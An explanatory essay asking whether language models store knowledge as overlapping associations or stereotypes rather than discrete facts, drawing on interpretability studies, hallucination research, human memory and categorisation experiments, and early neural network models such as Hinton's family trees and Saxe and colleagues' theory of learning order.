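# Do language models store knowledge as associations and stereotypes, and why does that look human?

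## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. After developers train it on a very large body of text, it can answer questions about people, places and animals without being given a database to look them up in. Researchers disagree about how it stores what it has learned. One view is that it stores mostly or only overlapping associations about what usually goes with what, rather than separate facts, and rebuilds a particular fact from those associations when a question calls for it. Psychologists have long described human memory in similar terms.

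Suppose a basketball player spent two seasons on the bench of a minor professional team, and someone asks a model who he is. The model correctly says that he played basketball, but wrongly adds that he is six feet six and went to the University of Kentucky. Both errors are plausible, because many professional players are about that tall and many went to Kentucky. A height of four feet nine would be just as false but much less plausible.

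Published errors have the same build. *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (2023) prints a model's sentence about the racer Freddie Frith, which puts his birth in London in 1929 and the start of his career in 1951. Frith came from Grimsby, his birth year was 1909, and he began racing in 1930. Every particular is wrong, yet the outline holds up: an English birthplace, and a start at about 22 where the real man started at about 21. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a test of answers about athletes, small models mostly failed a strict grading by getting the person right and adding achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. (Some of the failures came from a cap on answer length and from unreadable verdicts by the automatic grader, so the pattern is firmer than the rate.)

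A store of discrete facts should behave differently. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object (Paris, capital of, France), and someone can retrieve or change it independently of the others. In an ordinary database, for example, if the player's row lists a sport but no college, a query for the college returns nothing, whatever the other rows contain. A bad entry or a mix-up between two rows can still produce a wrong answer, but nothing in the database's design makes that answer typical of basketball players.

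Unlike a table, a store of associations has no blank entry to return when a fact is missing. An association is a learned link that makes one item more likely to come to mind, or to be predicted, given another. "Basketball player" is linked to tall heights and to certain colleges, and those links affect what is predicted about a particular player whether or not the player's own name is linked to a height or a college.

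### The word "stereotype"

In short, the view is that models store stereotypes, though philosophers, linguists and social psychologists use the word "stereotype" differently.

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the word "stereotype" for the conventional picture of a normal member of a kind, such as tigers or gold. On his account, a speaker must have this picture to count as knowing the word. The stereotype of a tiger, for example, includes stripes. A stereotype can be wrong about a particular member of the kind, since an albino tiger is still a tiger, and even about the kind as a whole.

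In 1978 the linguist Ellen Prince, who was interested in what speakers can leave unsaid, wrote about "stereotypic tacit assumptions". In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) explain that "Alice has a dog" is a tacit assumption about one person, while "people have dogs" is a stereotypic one, about a class. Alice can tell Bob that she has to walk her dog without first explaining that dogs need walking, because he shares the stereotypic assumptions. They add that these assumptions are not strictly facts. "Countries have presidents" is false of many countries, but it is probable enough that most people associate it with the concept of a country.

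Social psychologists use "stereotypes" to mean beliefs about groups of people. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan asked four models for the characteristics that go with 87 social categories, including genders, races and occupations. They sorted the replies into 14 dimensions, such as ability. The replies predicted how the models told stories about the same groups.

The claim about storage uses "stereotype" in its widest sense, to mean the set of properties expected of a typical member of a category, whether or not every member has them. Social stereotypes are only one kind. A model could be free of prejudice against any group and still store its knowledge of birds, bridges and point guards as stereotypes. A prejudiced reply, taken alone, is also poor evidence about how the same model stores an unrelated fact, such as the capital of France.

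No one person put the claim forward. It sums up experiments on human memory, theories of how networks learn, and studies that trace or alter what happens inside a model. Most of the people who did that work were asking narrower questions, and some would probably reject the summary. Patel put the idea bluntly by naming one chapter of *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a podcast interview with two AI researchers, "Intelligence is just associations", though a chapter title is not a theory. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) gathers a range of hypotheses about how models hold and use knowledge. The blog post *Locating and Editing Knowledge in LMs* describes a popular line of work with a rival view, in which facts have a place in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) where an engineer can find and overwrite them. The post's author does not believe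 in the approach.

### The parts of a transformer

Testing the claim requires some knowledge of how language models work. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that split their input into words or pieces of words and keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a code for the word at that position. The model then updates it through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in.

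Attention heads, which make up half of each layer, carry information from one position to another. In "The college that Wilson Brown attended was", a head working at the last word can fetch something from the position of "Brown". The other half of the layer, the MLP layer (also called a feed-forward network), works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron fires more or less strongly depending on the vector it reads, and then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly it fired. If *a*₁ is the firing of the first neuron and **v**₁ its fixed vector, and so on up to the *n*th, the MLP layer turns the residual stream **x** into

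**x** + *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**v**ₙ

A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that stands for a property or concept, such as "is a basketball player". *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, describes two properties features need for ordinary vector arithmetic to work on them. Features that are present together must add up, and a feature that is present more strongly must have a longer vector in the same direction. A feature doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron, since one neuron's fixed vector can push along several features at once, and many neurons can push along the same feature.

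After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every word in its vocabulary, which gives each word a score called a logit. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

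Contributions to the residual stream add up, so one answer can have many sources. In an invented example with only three colleges, "basketball player" adds 2 to Duke's logit, 1.5 to Kentucky's and 0 to Butler's. With no other contribution, Duke gets 57 per cent of the probability, Kentucky 35 and Butler 8. If the name of a famous player who went to Butler adds 4 to Butler's logit, Butler rises to 82 per cent. Few texts mention an obscure player who also went to Butler, so his name adds only 1. The same addition that favours the correct answer for the famous player then favours a typical but wrong one for the obscure player, with Duke at 51 per cent and Butler at 19.

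Both sides can accept this sum, but they disagree about where the name's own contribution comes from. If it comes from components that serve only this fact, the fact is in effect stored as a discrete record. If those components also serve other players, other colleges and the towns around them, the model is rebuilding the fact from associations.

### Four predictions

The view becomes testable as four predictions, each with an opposite under discrete storage.

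If models store knowledge as associations, the same components should serve many related facts, so switching off a group of neurons would degrade many of those facts at once. If each fact instead has its own components, an experimenter could remove one and leave related facts intact. Of the claim's predictions, this one concerns a model's internals most directly. Shared neurons alone would not confirm it, because networks may also pack unrelated features into the same neurons to save space, since those features seldom occur together (the superposition hypothesis). In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata contrasting this kind of grouping with the grouping of similar things.

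It also matters which part of the process the facts share. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere found that models often decode stored facts with a very simple linear function, and use the same function for facts of a similar type, as MIT News reported in March 2024. Facts that share a decoding function could still be stored separately.

Typicality is how well an item represents its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. A store of associations should return typical properties more reliably than exceptions, because everything learned about other birds supports "a robin flies" but counts against "a penguin does not fly". In a table of discrete facts, by contrast, the entry "flies: no" is as easy to look up as "flies: yes".

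The test has to control for frequency, because a store of separate records built from text could also be more reliable about whatever the text repeats. A fair comparison therefore needs typical and exceptional properties that writers mention about equally often. Writers may even mention typical properties less often than exceptional ones. As Weir and colleagues point out, someone who mentions a bear does not have to add that it has teeth, and writers probably mention that penguins can't fly more often than they mention that robins can. If a model recalled typical properties better even though they were mentioned less often, that would be fairly strong evidence for associations.

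The basketball player example illustrates filling in, which means supplying a missing detail from the category's typical value. If a model stored facts discretely, it would leave the detail blank or make errors that favor no particular answer. Rare subjects are the natural place to test this, since models invent most about what the training text seldom mentions. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare ones.

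*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that models guess because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank scores nothing. A program with perfectly discrete records would also guess if it were rewarded this way. The fact that a model answers at all is therefore weak evidence about how it stores knowledge. The evidence has to come from whether the guess matches the typical value for the category, and whether it shifts when the category changes from basketball players to jockeys.

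A simple version of filling in, in which the model always picks the better-known candidate, already looks doubtful. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models questions with one correct person and one distractor, and separately tested whether they could answer the relevant facts about each. All eight model settings missed a question that depended on an award. The correct answer was the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who is at least as well known as the distractor, the chemical engineer Frances Arnold.

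Some of the examples that models invent follow a pattern of words more than a picture of the category. When models in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) were asked in Italian to name kinds of things, they used the name of a real Venetian paving, *terrazzo alla veneziana*, as a template. They produced Genoese, Milanese and Florentine versions that nobody recognises as kinds of terrazzo. This is a kind of filling in, but swapping the city in the phrase would be enough to produce it.

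A refusal to answer also doesn't show that the model had nothing to fill the gap with. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model from Google's Gemma 2 family about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player, and it declined to answer. When they strengthened a direction in the residual stream that is normally active on names the model can recall facts about, the model invented an answer. It had material for an answer all along, and a separate signal of whether the name was familiar had helped to hold that answer back.

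The same study illustrates the opposite problem, that a test can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Ferrando and his co-authors classed a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They acknowledge that a model could guess some attributes without knowing the item. For example, a program that answered "Kentucky" for every player would sometimes be right, and a test that only counts right answers would record those answers as knowledge.

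Spill-over is a change in related knowledge caused by a change to one item. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it gives a new college for a player. Only that answer should change if the model stores facts discretely, but if it stores them as associations, other answers should change too, and more so the closer they are to the edited one. Some of those changes would be warranted, because a man who studied at a different college probably lived in a different town, and a database with a good reasoning program would draw the same conclusion. An unwarranted change, such as a new college for a teammate, is stronger evidence of associations, but the engineer still has to rule out general damage from the edit. If the edit also changes the model's answer about the boiling point of lead, the result shows something about the editing tool but very little about how the model relates one player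 to another.

A model may also store some facts separately and others as associations. For example, it could store the capital of France in dedicated components, because text repeats it so often, and reconstruct a bench player's college from associations. The claim's predictions can also fail independently of one another. Separate records read through a shared decoder would produce some sharing but little spill-over. Separate records plus a table of category averages, used whenever a record is missing, would fill gaps as in the basketball case, but exceptions would be as easy to recall as other facts.

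Separate records may be hard to find even where they exist. In Anthropic's notes, Chris Olah describes a tool that picked out 13 million features in a Claude model. These included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He tentatively infers that the model has at least a hundred times more features, all of them rarer, and suggests that some may be "memorization features" that are active on very little text. If he is right, a search that finds only broad, shared features is weak evidence that a model has no narrow ones.

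## How people store what they know

Much of the case for comparing language models with people rests on decades-old experiments. Psychologists couldn't observe memory directly, so they timed people answering simple questions and studied the mistakes people made when remembering a story, a room or a list of words.

### From a tree to a network

One early theory of human knowledge looked much like a database. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people keep concepts in a tree, with "canary" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". In their model, a person stores each property once, at the highest level where it generally holds, so "can sing" goes with canary, "can fly" with bird and "has skin" with animal. Exceptions are stored lower down, so the entry for "ostrich" includes that it can't fly. To check whether a canary has skin, a person must climb two levels, which should take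 longer than checking whether it can sing. Collins and Quillian timed people on sentences like these and found roughly that pattern, with each level adding about 75 milliseconds.

Other results did not fit the tree well. Carol Conrad reported in 1972 that the delays depended mostly on how often people mention a property when they describe the thing, and much less on the property's level in the tree. A year later, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, though both are one level below "bird". People also agreed faster that a bear is an animal than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" is the closer category.

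In 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replaced the tree with a network whose links vary in strength. When someone reads "robin", that concept becomes active, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring concepts, weakening as it goes. Robin has a stronger link to bird than goose has, so people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a goose is. This theory, called spreading activation, is the standard picture of memory as a web of associations. The network can also represent discrete facts, because many of its links carry labels such as "is a kind of", which give the relation between a subject and an object.

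### The fan effect

John Anderson's 1974 experiment has the same ambiguity. His participants memorised 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A lawyer is in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in two or three. Participants then had to say whether they had studied a given sentence. They took about 1.1 seconds when the person and the place each appeared in one studied sentence, and nearly 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three. Each additional fact about the lawyer slowed recognition of the others. Psychologists call this the fan effect, after the fan of links leading out from a concept.

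Anderson explained the fan effect by supposing that a concept has a limited amount of activation to divide among its links. If "lawyer" has one link, that link gets all the activation, but if it has three, each gets about a third, which slows recall. An indexed database does not slow down this way when someone adds another row about the lawyer. But in Anderson's theory, people still store each sentence as a separate record, and the records share only the concept "lawyer" and its limited activation. The fan effect is therefore good evidence that facts about one subject interfere with each other at recall, but weak evidence that people store them as one blend.

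If each new fact about lawyers slows recall of the others, an expert on lawyers should be the slowest person to answer questions about them. But Barbara Hayes-Roth found in 1977 that this interference seemed to disappear for facts that people had practised very heavily. In 1978, Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr found that it also shrank when the facts belonged to one theme, such as the christening of a ship.

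In 1980, Lynne Reder and Anderson reported that the slowdown returned when they made the false sentences fit the theme too. Participants had probably been checking whether a sentence suited what they knew about the person in general. This no longer worked once the false sentences also suited him, so they had to recall the particular fact. If so, people can answer the same question from a general impression or from a specific memory, depending on whether the general impression is enough.

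### Why a robin is a better bird

Rips and his colleagues had found that people classify typical members of a category faster, but not what makes those members typical. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that members of a category may overlap, as relatives do, even if no property is common to all of them. One member might have properties A and B, the next B and C, and the next C and D.

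Rosch and Mervis chose six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 items in each. The furniture ranged from chair, which people rate as very typical, down to telephone. Each of 400 students was given six items and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each. Rosch and Mervis scored every attribute from 1 to 20 by counting how many items in the category had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. If ten pieces of furniture have legs and people sit on four, a chair would get 14 points from those two attributes.

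The totals put the items in nearly the same order as typicality ratings that Rosch had collected earlier. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean an identical order. Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suspected that people feel sure all furniture has something in common, even when they can't name it, because they are thinking of typical items such as chairs and tables.

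How typical something seems depends partly on how often people see it, and most people see more robins than penguins. But frequency doesn't explain every difference. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, gives the counterexample of rugs and tables. Its author sees both every day, yet table comes third and rug thirteenth in the furniture list that Rosch and Mervis used. Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings that nobody had seen before the experiment. When a string overlapped more with its own category and less with the others, people learned it more easily, identified it faster, and rated it as more typical.

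None of this settles how people store categories. Rosch and Mervis said they were describing the structure of categories, not how the mind processes them. A person with no general picture of furniture could produce the same ratings. In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people store individual examples and judge a new item by its total similarity to them. A chair resembles more of the stored examples of furniture than a telephone does, so it counts as more typical. Douglas Hintzman took this idea further in 1986 with a computer simulation that stored a separate trace of every experience. When he prompted it with a category's name, it activated all the traces at once, and their blend resembled a typical member that he had never shown it.

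Typicality effects are therefore evidence that people don't look up one record at a time, like reading a single row of a table. People could still store separate records, because a system that pools many records when it answers will also favour typical examples.

### Memories rebuilt to fit

Earlier evidence of filling in comes from Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, had English readers retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after minutes, weeks or longer. In their versions, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing. The readers often left out the ghosts or explained them away, because the ghosts made little sense to them. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory around a general outline, which he called a schema.

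Bartlett's methods were loose. He tested people at irregular intervals and did not press them to be exact. In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people invented less when pressed to be exact, so some of Bartlett's participants may have been trying to tell a good story rather than an accurate one.

William Brewer and James Treyens ran a cleaner test in 1981. They left people for about half a minute in what looked like a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked what had been in the office. Of 30 people, 29 remembered the desk and the chair, only 8 remembered the skull, and 9 remembered books, though the office had none. In 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann had written much the same about how people see each other. He wrote that we notice one trait of a familiar type and "fill in the rest of the picture by means of the stereotypes we ..." (quoted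 in a draft of *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2015).

People make errors like these even when they are only remembering lists of words. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read people lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", each chosen because people associate it with a word that was not on the list, here "sleep". Participants recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 55 per cent in the second, which used longer lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard.

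Such an error shows which associations a person has, but not when those associations caused the error. The participant may have thought of "sleep" while listening and stored it with the real words, or may have thought of it only at the test. Similarly, people who reported books in the office may have had a memory of seeing them, or may have made a sensible guess about what an office contains.

People can fail to recall details that are still in memory. In 1978 Richard Anderson and James Pichert had people read about a house from the viewpoint of either a burglar or a home buyer. After people had recalled all they could, the experimenters asked them to take the other viewpoint and try again. They then recalled details that they had stored but left out the first time.

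Response times have a similar weakness. John Anderson, known for the fan effect, argued in the same year that more than one combination of storage and retrieval can produce any given pattern of times, because a difference in how people search for something can cancel a difference in how they store it. Times can still rule out a particular combination, as they did with a tree that people search at a steady pace, but they can't show which of the remaining combinations is right.

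### How a minority trait becomes the stereotype

Books are typical of offices, and most offices do have them, but people also accept general statements that are false of nearly every case. Linguists call a sentence like "tigers have stripes" a generic, because it describes a kind without saying how many of its members it covers. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that people judge generics strangely. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does, and reject "books are paperbacks", though most books are. They accept "ducks lay eggs", which is true only of adult females, and reject "ducks are female", which is true of at least as many ducks.

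Leslie argues that generics express a basic way of generalising, which children have before they learn to use words like "most", and that people need only a few cases to generalise this way when the property is dangerous or otherwise striking. Someone can accept the mosquito sentence without expecting the next mosquito to be infected, so agreeing with a generic is a poor measure of what a person expects of a typical member.

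Four economists have given a more exact account of how a rare trait can come to stand for a group. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people overrate traits that distinguish a group from others. A trait *t* is representative of a group *G* to the extent that this ratio is high:

*R*(*t*) = Pr(*t* | *G*) / Pr(*t* | not *G*)

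The numerator of *R*(*t*) is the share of the group that has the trait, and the denominator is the share of a comparison group that has it. One version of their model calculates a belief by multiplying each trait's true share by *R*(*t*) raised to a power θ (theta), then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The belief is accurate if θ is 0. As θ rises, distinctive traits get more weight and the others get less.

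*Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) gives the shares for hair colour among the Irish and worldwide. The shares for red hair are accurate, and the others are approximate. The last column applies the formula with θ set to 1.

| Hair colour | Irish | World | Ratio | Believed share of the Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 41% |
| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 2.9 | 47% |
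| Dark brown | 50% | 85% | 0.6 | 12% |

Half of the Irish have dark brown hair, but so does most of the world, so the colour does little to distinguish them. Red hair is ten times as common among the Irish as elsewhere. A tenth of them have it, but the model predicts that people will believe two fifths do. Raising θ to 2 would increase that believed share to 74 per cent. In the model's most extreme version, people think only of the most representative type and believe that every Irish person has red hair.

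The same calculation explains the stereotype of Florida less well. The 2015 draft by Bordalo and colleagues gives the share of people aged 65 and over as 17.3 per cent in Florida and 13.5 per cent in the United States, a ratio of only 1.3. With θ at 1, the believed share rises to about 22 per cent, well short of a state full of pensioners. Either people distort the share much more strongly in this case, or films and retirement advertisements contribute to the stereotype.

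The ratio depends on the comparison group, so the stereotype should change when that group does. Bordalo and colleagues expect the Irish to seem Catholic rather than red-haired when compared with the Scots, who also have plenty of red hair. They tested the general idea with pictures of cartoon children in T-shirts. In one condition, a group of 25 girls had 13 in purple and 12 in green, as did a group of 25 boys. In the other, the boys' green shirts became blue. After looking for 15 seconds and answering a few unrelated questions, 301 participants said which colour had been the most common in each group. The share who wrongly chose the less common colour rose from 35 to 46 per cent when only one group wore that colour. Results varied a good deal across similar experiments, though five of six samples went in the predicted direction.

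One assumption of the model is that people store the full, correct distribution in memory and distort it only when they retrieve it. If that is right, someone can store accurate knowledge and still answer in stereotypes. The T-shirt experiment can't confirm this assumption, because participants saw the two groups side by side, and the contrast may have drawn their attention to the green shirts from the start.

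The ratio can't explain generics by itself either. It accounts for the mosquito sentence, since other insects almost never carry the virus. But only books are paperbacks, so the ratio for "books are paperbacks" is as high as it can be, and people still reject that sentence.

### Causes and definitions

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that shared properties are not enough to explain why a concept groups certain things together, since any two things share endlessly many. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than a tonne and exist on Earth. They proposed that people's theories about causes determine which properties matter. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool with his clothes on, most people would conclude that he is drunk, though few have stored "jumps into pools clothed" as a fact about drunk people. They infer this from what they believe alcohol does to judgment.

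In studies published in 1989, Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk. Young children tended to call it a skunk, while older ones insisted that it was still a raccoon. By that age, they had a belief about what makes an animal the kind it is, and this belief outweighed how the animal looked and smelled.

People can know a strict rule and still find some cases better examples than others. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 23, although they know that a number is either odd or it isn't. So a typicality effect doesn't prove that people know only what is typical. A causal theory supports conclusions about cases nobody has encountered, which a simple tally of what occurs together does not. This is true even if, as a defender of associations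 could argue, a causal theory is itself a set of learned links between causes and effects.

### Two kinds of store

People also remember things that happened once. A driver can recall both where she parked this morning and where spaces are usually free, but an average over past mornings would tell her only where spaces are usually free. Brain damage can impair memory for events while largely sparing knowledge of facts. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The three could not reliably say what they had done that day, yet they had attended ordinary schools, learned to read, and knew a fairly normal range of facts.

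Semantic dementia causes roughly the opposite losses. Patients remember recent events comparatively well but gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. They tend to first lose the details that distinguish one kind of thing from similar kinds. Sasha Bozeat and colleagues reported in 2003 that a patient who drew a duck from memory gave it four legs. This is better evidence for shared storage than a slow answer is, because the damage affected many concepts together and pushed the errors towards the typical animal. But a patient might also fall back on the typical animal because general knowledge is stored separately and survived the damage.

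In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained the two abilities with one theory, called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus can store an experience after a single exposure, and it gives each one its own pattern of active cells, with little overlap even between similar experiences. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses overlapping patterns and changes only slightly with each experience. The overlap lets the cortex find what many experiences have in common, but it also means that fast learning would damage what the cortex already stores, as it does in simulated networks. In the theory, the hippocampus therefore replays new memories over days or longer, mixed in with other experience, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually.

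The cortex may not always learn slowly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats which already knew where several flavours of food lay in an arena could learn a new pairing of flavour and place in one trial. The rats still remembered it after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. New knowledge that fits what an animal already knows seems to reach the cortex quickly. With that correction, the theory is that people have both fairly separate records of particulars and overlapping storage of regularities, which the argument about language models treats as alternatives.

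Some brain cells respond to a particular person, which might look like the best evidence that the brain keeps separate records. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* traces the idea of such cells to a joke. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students about an imaginary surgeon who removed one cell from a patient's brain and with it every memory of the patient's mother. In the early 2000s Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues recorded from patients who had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. They found a cell that fired for seven different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and not for other people or objects. Cells that responded to Oprah Winfrey's picture also responded to her written name, so they were not reacting to colour or brightness.

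Quiroga thinks that each of these concept cells responds to more than one person, and that many cells respond to each person. If Aniston had only one cell, he points out, an electrode would have had almost no chance of hitting it. Starting from an estimate that people can tell about 20,000 concepts apart, his team calculated that millions of cells respond to each concept and that each cell responds to dozens of concepts, often related ones. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a cell for Harry Potter that might also fire for his friend Ron Weasley, or for Gandalf, a wizard from a different story.

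A cell can also look more selective than it is, because researchers only have time to show a patient a small set of pictures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. According to McClelland's theory, that is where the separate records should be, so a selective cell there is poor evidence about how the cortex stores what people know about birds or furniture.

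## Why learning by error correction stores shared structure first

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists built small neural networks to see which features of human memory they would reproduce. Researchers can inspect every part of such a network, which they cannot do with a brain. Most of these networks learned by error correction. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights to shrink the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Language models learn in the same way, with the next word as the right answer.

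### Jets and Sharks

*Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (McClelland, 1981) describes one of the earliest of these networks, which does not learn. The network holds facts about 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own node, a simple unit that can be more or less active. His node is linked to nodes for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and job. An active node excites the nodes it is linked to. Nodes for alternatives, such as the three possible jobs, inhibit each other, and so do the nodes for the 27 men.

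When McClelland activated the node for "Jets", the network settled on a man in his twenties who was single and had a junior high school education. Each of those three traits applies to nine of the 15 Jets, but no Jet has all three. The network had combined separate records into a typical Jet.

McClelland then deleted the link between a Jet called Lance and his job, burglar, and activated Lance's name. Activation spread to Lance's known properties, and from there to John, Jim and George, who share his gang, age group and schooling and are all burglars. The "burglar" node reached 0.64 out of a maximum of 1. Because Jim and George are divorced, the "divorced" node reached 0.35, even though the network still had a link from Lance to "married".

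The network stopped filling in Lance's job when McClelland raised the strength of inhibition between the men's nodes from 0.03 to 0.05. Lance's node now suppressed the other men's nodes, so nothing activated "burglar". The same records can therefore produce a stereotypical answer or no answer, depending on how the network retrieves them. Filling in alone is no better evidence against separate records than typicality effects are. But McClelland built the links by hand, so his network can't show what kind of storage would result from learning.

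### Hinton's family trees

Five years later, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on facts that could be stored in a database. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. The trees contain 104 facts, each made up of a person, a relationship and the answer, such as Colin, aunt, and the names of Colin's aunts. Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked any two people as similar. But the 24 input units fed into only six hidden units, so the network could not give each person a separate hidden unit.

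Hinton trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network had learned them all. It answered all four remaining questions correctly in one run and three of the four in another.

One of the six hidden units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family, though none of the facts included a person's generation or branch. Hinton argued that a unit is more useful if it captures a regularity behind many facts than if it helps with only one fact.

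This network learned more than which people go together. Its useful associations were between features such as generation and relationship. A simple tally of pairs would have counted against the correct answer to each held-out question, because the person in the question never appeared with that answer in the training facts. Any claim that language models store associations needs to include associations between features.

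Sharing also led the network to slightly activate the corresponding person in the other family in all four held-out questions, though four questions make a very small test. Hinton doubted that the brain uses back-propagation, which he called "quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain", but he thought the brain might reduce its errors in some more plausible way.

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland took this approach much further in their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004). They trained a network on the properties of plants and animals and tracked its hidden units as it learned. The network separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. When they damaged the network with random noise, it tended to lose the fine distinctions before the broad ones, much as patients with semantic dementia do.

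### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It takes an item as input, passes it through a hidden layer, and predicts the item's properties. The network is linear, which means that each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. One of their examples has four items and seven properties:

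| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns, called modes, that add up to the original. Each mode links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it. Its singular value, *s*, measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

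The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, the two animals share two, as do the two plants, and an animal and a plant share one. The "living thing" mode treats all items alike, so the counts for any one item add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The "animal or plant" mode subtracts the counts for the opposite group, which leaves 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each leave 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers: √7 (about 2.65), √3 (about 1.73), 1 and 1.

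If *a* is how strongly the network has learned a mode so far, and τ (tau) is a constant that sets the pace of training, then

τ × (rate of change of *a*) = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The rate depends on *a* because the network has two layers of weights, and each layer changes faster when the other already carries more of the mode. A mode that starts near zero therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate set by *s*, then levels off at *s*. From a small starting strength ε (epsilon), this takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε). The logarithm changes little from one mode to the next, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

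If every mode starts at 0.0001, for example, "living thing" reaches half its final strength after 1.9τ, "animal or plant" after 2.8τ, and the two contrasts within the groups after 4.6τ. Each mode, once learned, adds the following to the network's prediction of whether an item flies:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animal or plant | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
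| Canary or salmon | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the network has learned only the top two modes, it gives both "salmon can fly" and "canary can fly" a value of 0.5, because half the animals in the table fly and the network can't yet tell these two apart. It already gives the right value of 1 for "salmon can move", which is true of both animals. Learning the contrast between canary and salmon then brings the salmon's value for flying back down to 0.

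In practice, the network learns the modes at overlapping times, so the salmon's value peaks at about 0.43 with the starting strength used above, and closer to 0.5 if the weights start smaller. The network's total error keeps falling even while this error grows. Saxe and colleagues compare the temporary mistake to false beliefs that children seem to form without anyone teaching them, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the modes at nearly the same pace and never makes this mistake.

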